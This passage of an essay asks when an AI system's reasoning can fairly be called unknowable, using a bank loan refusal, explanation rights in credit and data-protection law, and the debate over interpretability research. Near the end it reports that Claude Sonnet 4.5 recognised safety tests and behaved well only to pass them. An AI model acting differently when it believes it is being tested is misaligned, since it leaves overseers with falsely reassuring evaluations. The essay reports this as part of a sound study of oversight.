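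According to Mondaq's *CFPB Withdraws Dozens of Guidance Documents as Part of Deregulatory Push*, the CFPB wanted to reduce the burden on companies, avoid overlap with other agencies, and remove guidance that went beyond the law. These reasons apply to all the withdrawn documents, so they don't show that the CFPB now accepts complexity as a defence. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* adds that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

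The CFPB can withdraw its reading of the Act, but only Congress can change the Act itself, which still requires specific reasons and has no exception for lenders with complicated software. Applicants have lost an official statement they could quote, and perhaps some chance that the CFPB would enforce that reading. They can still make the same argument from the Act's wording, though a court would have to decide whether to accept it.

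### Kroll's argument that inscrutability is a choice

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues that it is a mistake to treat inscrutability as a property of the technology. He reasons that people design every system, choose it over the alternatives and judge it fit for some purpose, so they must have had grounds for that judgment, and outsiders can ask to see them. If a lender trained a network on whatever data it had and never considered what the results should capture, Kroll would call that malpractice. In his view, calling such a system inscrutable diverts attention from the people who chose it and from their power over those it affects.

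He proposes that people can understand a system without tracing its mechanism, either by examining its design, including its goals and the alternatives its makers rejected, or by examining its outcomes. He cites the news organisation ProPublica, which studied COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely arrested people are to be arrested again. ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people.

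Kroll doubts that a right to individual explanations would help much. An explanation given to one person reveals little about how a system treats a group. Systems can also produce plausible explanations for wrong answers, which may lead people to trust those answers more. He thinks policy should focus on validating systems instead of explaining each output.

Kroll is right that someone chose to use the bank's network and should answer for it. But the network's purpose and record don't explain a particular output. The bank's design documents and default statistics are the same for the woman it refused as for the man it approved, so they can't show why it treated the two differently. Kroll acknowledges that it is hard to tell why a company showed a particular advertisement to a particular person, and calls this inability a design choice. Even if it is, holding the company responsible for that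 choice doesn't explain why the person saw the advertisement.

CK's case supports Kroll in one respect, since the obstacle she faced was a company's refusal to disclose its method. It also shows why individual explanations matter. Her request revealed an apparent conflict between two assessments of the same person, which an audit of the company's average accuracy could easily have missed.

### Owing reasons without knowing the mechanism

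The three rules cover different decisions, but they require explanations at a similar level of detail.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the person can demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on a listed high-risk system, if no other EU law gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
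| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit and similar decisions | The specific reasons |

These rules require an explanation of which facts about a person led to the result, not an account of features and circuits. A bank can often find out which facts mattered by changing them and running the network again. Lenders gave reasons long before they had neural networks, and nobody expected them to describe what happened in a loan officer's brain. Rao claims that some rules demand the impossible, but his theorem concerns explanations that reproduce every output exactly, which these rules don't require.

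Sometimes a bank cannot find a truthful reason to give for the network's refusal. It can still meet its obligations, because it chose the network and can choose another method. It can reassess the application with a simpler model, or have an officer decide it afresh and give the officer's own reasons. It must not keep the network's refusal and attach the officer's guess about why the network refused, since that guess might not be the reason actually applied.

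Both the GDPR and American credit law hold the organisation that made a decision responsible when nobody can explain it, even though a duty to explain can't guarantee that an explanation exists. A court can therefore rule against a bank that doesn't explain why it refused credit, without deciding whether the reasons are unknowable or the bank just hasn't explained them.

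## The evidence needed before an AI's reasoning is called unknowable

If the bank tells its applicant that nobody could ever understand its network's reasoning, it needs evidence for that claim. The ten requirements below combine lessons from philosophy, astronomy and computer science about what failed searches show. No regulator or scientific body has adopted them as rules.

### Ten requirements

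Each requirement prevents a particular mistake.

1. Name the inquirer, the tools and the level of detail, and decide in advance what would count as an adequate explanation. Otherwise "our analyst failed with this tool" easily turns into "no human could succeed", and the bank can dismiss any explanation as incomplete.
2. Show that the behaviour reproduces. If a clerk's typing error caused the refusal, entering the form correctly will reverse it, and searching the network for a deeper reason would be a waste of time.
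3. Exclude ordinary explanations. The network may rely on a leaked cue, such as a reference number that reveals which branch handled the form, or it may have memorised a similar case. The analyst can scramble the number and search the training data for near-copies of the application. The decision may also be the sum of many small rules of thumb. If she finds that 400 details each shift the score slightly, she has learned how the network decided, even though there is no short reason to give. Without these checks, she might mistake a mundane flaw for profound reasoning.
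4. Use several methods that fail for different reasons. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations, including requests disguised in ways the detectors had not met in training. A single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not even fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new disguises, while an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. Anyone who had used only the autoencoder might have concluded that the activations held no reliable sign of harmful intent.
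5. Measure how often the search finds planted mechanisms of comparable size and difficulty, and how often it reports mechanisms that aren't there. Otherwise nobody can tell a thorough search from a weak one.
6. State what the search left out, such as parts of the network, kinds of input or forms of explanation. A method that holds attention fixed can't find a mechanism in the attention, and readers who don't know about the gap will think the search was complete.
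7. Try to teach people the pattern, with examples, feedback and plenty of time, and teach a control group something of known difficulty. This guards against mistaking a concept that people lack for one they can't acquire.
8. Give outsiders full access to the weights, activations and training data, and let them repeat the search. They may find an explanation that the company lacked the skill or the motive to find.
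9. Give a positive reason why further searches must fail. Past failures are weak evidence about methods that nobody has invented yet.
10. Say what would reopen the case, such as a new tool that finds twice as many planted mechanisms. Otherwise people may repeat the conclusion long after the evidence for it is out of date.

Weaker claims need fewer of these. In the table, each claim also needs the evidence listed for the claims above it.

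| Claim | Additional evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Unexplained so far | A precise claim, reproducible behaviour, and a statement of what the search left out |
| Beyond present methods | Ordinary explanations excluded, several methods, measured detection, outside replication, and a condition for reopening the case |
| Too costly in practice | A reason why even improved methods would cost too much |
| Impossible for humans, even with tools | Failed attempts to teach people, and a reason why no human could grasp an explanation |
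| Impossible for any inquirer | A reason that applies to every possible mind |

The reason has to match the claim. A proof that finding the smallest circuit takes too long supports a claim about computing time, but not one about the limits of the human mind. The two impossibility claims depend mainly on a reason that matches them, because detection rates can be measured only for mechanisms that someone is able to plant. Even a valid proof would have to specify the tools it applies to.

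### When an explanation is good enough

Whether a search for an explanation has failed depends on what counts as finding one. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case where two research teams studied the same task and proposed seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of the same model's mechanism. To help researchers choose between such explanations, the paper collects "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

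An explanation must first be valid, which means it must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out to be false. The explanation "the network compares debts with income" meets these conditions only if the analyst says where in the network the comparison happens and what should change when she alters it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three virtues the most important for choosing between valid explanations:

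- *Simplicity* can mean positing few entities, taking few bits to write down, or having a short program. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, and the field has not settled on one.
- *Fruitfulness* is success at predicting data that nobody had when they devised the explanation.
- An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small change to it would be an improvement.

They define the last of these as being at a local maximum of

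log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data.

Suppose the analyst's explanation is that the network refuses people whose debts exceed half their income. She gives each of the explanation's predictions a probability of 95 percent, and it is wrong about 5 of the 100 decisions she has examined. If both terms are in bits, correcting one error adds log₂(0.95/0.05), or about 4.2, to the first term. An exception for one applicant's street might correct one error but take 20 bits to write, which would lower the score by about 16. A clause about late payments might take 15 bits and correct all five errors, which would raise the score by about 6. Her first explanation was therefore easy to vary, and she should replace it.

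We can rank explanations by these virtues, but how good an explanation must be depends on its purpose. The bank could decide before the search that an explanation is good enough for the applicant if it names the facts that led to the refusal and correctly predicts the network's decision on 19 of 20 altered applications. An engineer who wants to repair the network would also need to know which internal steps to change.

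Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most promising way to evaluate explanations is *compact proofs*, which use an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for it. Researchers can find a small network's exact accuracy without understanding it by running it on every possible input. A good explanation should let them guarantee nearly as high a figure with much less computation. This would give them a way to measure understanding, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

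### The standard applied to race recognition from X-rays

The evidence that networks can predict patients' race from X-rays falls well short of showing that their reasoning is unknowable. The researchers who reported the result in 2022 did not claim that it was.

| Requirement | Met? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise claim | Partly | The researchers asked which features of the images reveal race, but named no inquirer who could never find out. |
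| Reproducible behaviour | Yes | Networks succeeded on several types of scan, and later networks did too. |
| Ordinary explanations excluded | No | Later work traced part of the signal to how technicians took and processed the images. |
| Several independent methods | Partly | The tests mostly altered images or compared patient data, and did not trace the network's computation step by step. |
| Measured detection | No | The researchers did not plant a known cue to see whether their tests would find it. |
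| Statement of what the search left out | Partly | They listed the factors they had tested, so readers can work out some of what is missing. |
| Attempt to teach people | No | They did not test whether radiologists could learn the task with practice. |
| Outside replication | Partly | Other teams found similar effects, but with networks of their own. |
| Reason why further searches must fail | No | A pattern too faint for the eye may still be easy to measure. |
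| Condition for reopening the case | No | The researchers did not set one, though others continued the search. |

This evidence supports only the weakest claim, "unexplained so far", and only for the part of the signal that known cues don't account for. It doesn't show that present methods can't explain that part, because nobody has measured how often they would miss a cue of this kind.

Researchers could measure that with fairly little effort. They could add a faint texture to the X-rays of a random half of the patients, train a network to tell the two halves apart, and ask a second team to work out what the network relies on. If filtering and masking the images usually revealed the texture, their failure to reveal the race cue would be stronger evidence that the cue is unknowable. Radiologists could also practise predicting race with feedback, while a control group practised spotting the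 texture.

### Stopping a search

People can have good reasons to stop searching long before they have grounds to call anything unknowable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, advises researchers to set a time limit on exploratory projects. The team aims for two weeks but says the ideal length varies. At the end, the researchers should look for an objective task that would test their findings, and move on if they can't think of one. The rule is meant to keep them from spending months on a dead end, not to establish that there was nothing to find.

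Suppose another week's work on the refused application would cost the bank €2,000 and has a 5 percent chance of producing an explanation worth €10,000 to the bank. The expected benefit is €500, so the bank saves money by stopping, even though it thinks an explanation may well exist. If new software cut the cost to €200, the bank should resume the search, although the network would be no easier to understand in principle.

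This calculation leaves out the explanation's value to the applicant, which may be much greater than its value to the bank. A regulator could reasonably require the bank to search longer than its own interests justify. When the bank stops, it should record how long it searched, how well its methods did on planted mechanisms, and why it gave up.

### The dispute over mechanistic research

Researchers disagree about how much effort to spend on explaining networks through their internal mechanisms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for much more effort in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He thinks many of AI's risks come from opacity, because developers who can't see inside a model can't rule out that it is deceiving them. They also can't collect convincing evidence of deception, which makes it hard to win support for precautions.

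Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He hopes it will eventually work something like a brain scan for models. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, because he feared that AI might become extremely powerful before people could examine it properly. He was optimistic because of recent progress, such as Anthropic's discovery of more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would make 30 million at most 3 percent of the total.

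The following month, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued the opposite in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. They also give a list of disappointments:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
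- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different set of sentences.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in one task. Those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

This record is a good reason to distrust a new method until somebody has tested it thoroughly, but it is much weaker evidence about methods that work differently.

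Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could compress a model of several terabytes into a paragraph. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. This is plausible for a model's entire behaviour, but the refused applicant is asking about one decision. Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to deal with unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones, and a short explanation is likely to leave them out. An analyst can investigate an unusual case once she knows about it, but a summary of the network's typical behaviour won't help her anticipate it.

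Hendrycks and Hiscott still want people to look inside models. They favour *representation engineering*, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and alters them, for example to make a model more honest. They think planners should assume that the mechanistic approach will fail. That is sensible advice for someone who needs a safety plan soon, even if the approach could eventually work.

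Google DeepMind's team took a position between these two. After the experiment with harmful requests and similar results elsewhere, it made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) likewise found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of autoencoders, such as spotting poor-quality data. By December the DeepMind team had given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal, saying it was disappointed by the progress that it and others had made. It now chooses practical problems and tries the simplest methods first.

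DeepMind's researchers had spent years on the problem and had good reason to be discouraged, but they didn't claim that networks are unknowable. Smith and colleagues wrote that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws in autoencoders from fixable ones, and the December post said that more ambitious goals might still succeed with time and investment.

Anthropic's interpretability team later moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but was now giving more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons included that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Anthropic increasingly needed to investigate why its models had misbehaved. The change reflects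 a greater need for interpretability, but it also suggests that full understanding was too far off to wait for.

### Cheaper searches

Explanations that take too many resources to find one year may be practical to find the next. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, as saying that a large part of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the apparent mess comes largely from bad tools and a failure of imagination.

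One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. He thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes, because it also responds to foxes' faces but not to a snail's shell.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that his preliminary audit of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, left only 2 to 4 percent of the units he counted unexplained.

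Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, so part of the increase may come from an easier test. He also points out that a neuron may do something quite different in combination with others. Knowing what each neuron in the loan network responds to would not by itself explain the refusal.

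GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so if even part of the increase is real, anyone who called the other 98 percent of its neurons unknowable in 2023 mistook the limits of the tools for a property of the network.

AI systems can now do more of the searching themselves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies an AI agent that designs experiments on parts of a network, runs them and refines its hypotheses. The agent's conclusions appeared to match human researchers' explanations, but a closer look showed that this agreement can be misleading. For example, the human explanation may be incomplete, or an agent may have read it in a published paper and repeated it.

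Automated searches can also produce more false explanations. If an agent tests 1,000 wrong hypotheses and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass. Automation should make real mechanisms easier to find, but people will still need to measure how often it reports mechanisms that don't exist.

### Validation where an explanation is missing

An organisation that can't explain a system can still test whether its outputs are reliable. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should put more emphasis on this kind of validation, before and after a system comes into use, with independent auditors and liability for harm. They classify systems by whether they are valid and whether people can explain them. They think tested reliability can justify using a valid but opaque system, such as a medical diagnostic tool. In their view,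 systems that are unreliable and opaque are the most dangerous, because nobody can find the source of their errors, and regulators should ban them in some cases.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, notes that human experts often make good decisions but explain them inaccurately afterwards, and that we trust them because of their record. He argues that approximate explanations of AI models can likewise support scientific knowledge if researchers state the explanations' limits and test them against evidence. In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers suggest questioning an AI system much as we question people, by changing the assumptions, checking its answers for consistency and confronting it with contradictions. They accept that a system might pass all these checks and still be trying to deceive us.

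Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's existing safety tests unexpectedly fell to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a pattern linked to test recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Testing behaviour alone had given a falsely reassuring result. To discover this, the researchers needed access to the model's internals, but not a full explanation of the model.

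Validation also provides little evidence about rare failures. If an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 0.1 percent. A million decisions could still include up to 1,000 serious errors.

The loan network is a fairly good candidate for validation because it handles many similar cases and the bank eventually learns which borrowers repay. But the bank learns less about the people it refuses, unless it approves a few of them as an experiment or finds out how they fared with other lenders. Validation also wouldn't explain the decision to the applicant. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel themselves warn that it must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque when developers could explain them at reasonable cost.

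### The cost of being wrong

If the bank wrongly calls its network's reasoning unknowable, it may never discover the mistake, because it will have no reason to keep looking. A faulty rule could go on rejecting people for years, and other lenders could use the same excuse.

Wrongly assuming that an explanation is within reach can also do harm. Researchers may spend years on a method that doesn't work, or a regulator may approve a dangerous system because its developer promises to explain it later. People who are determined to find an explanation may also accept a false one.

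The bank can guard against both mistakes because it can decide whether to use the network without first settling whether the network is knowable. If the bank can't explain or validate the network's decisions, it can stop using the network for loans now and keep a copy of the weights for researchers to study.
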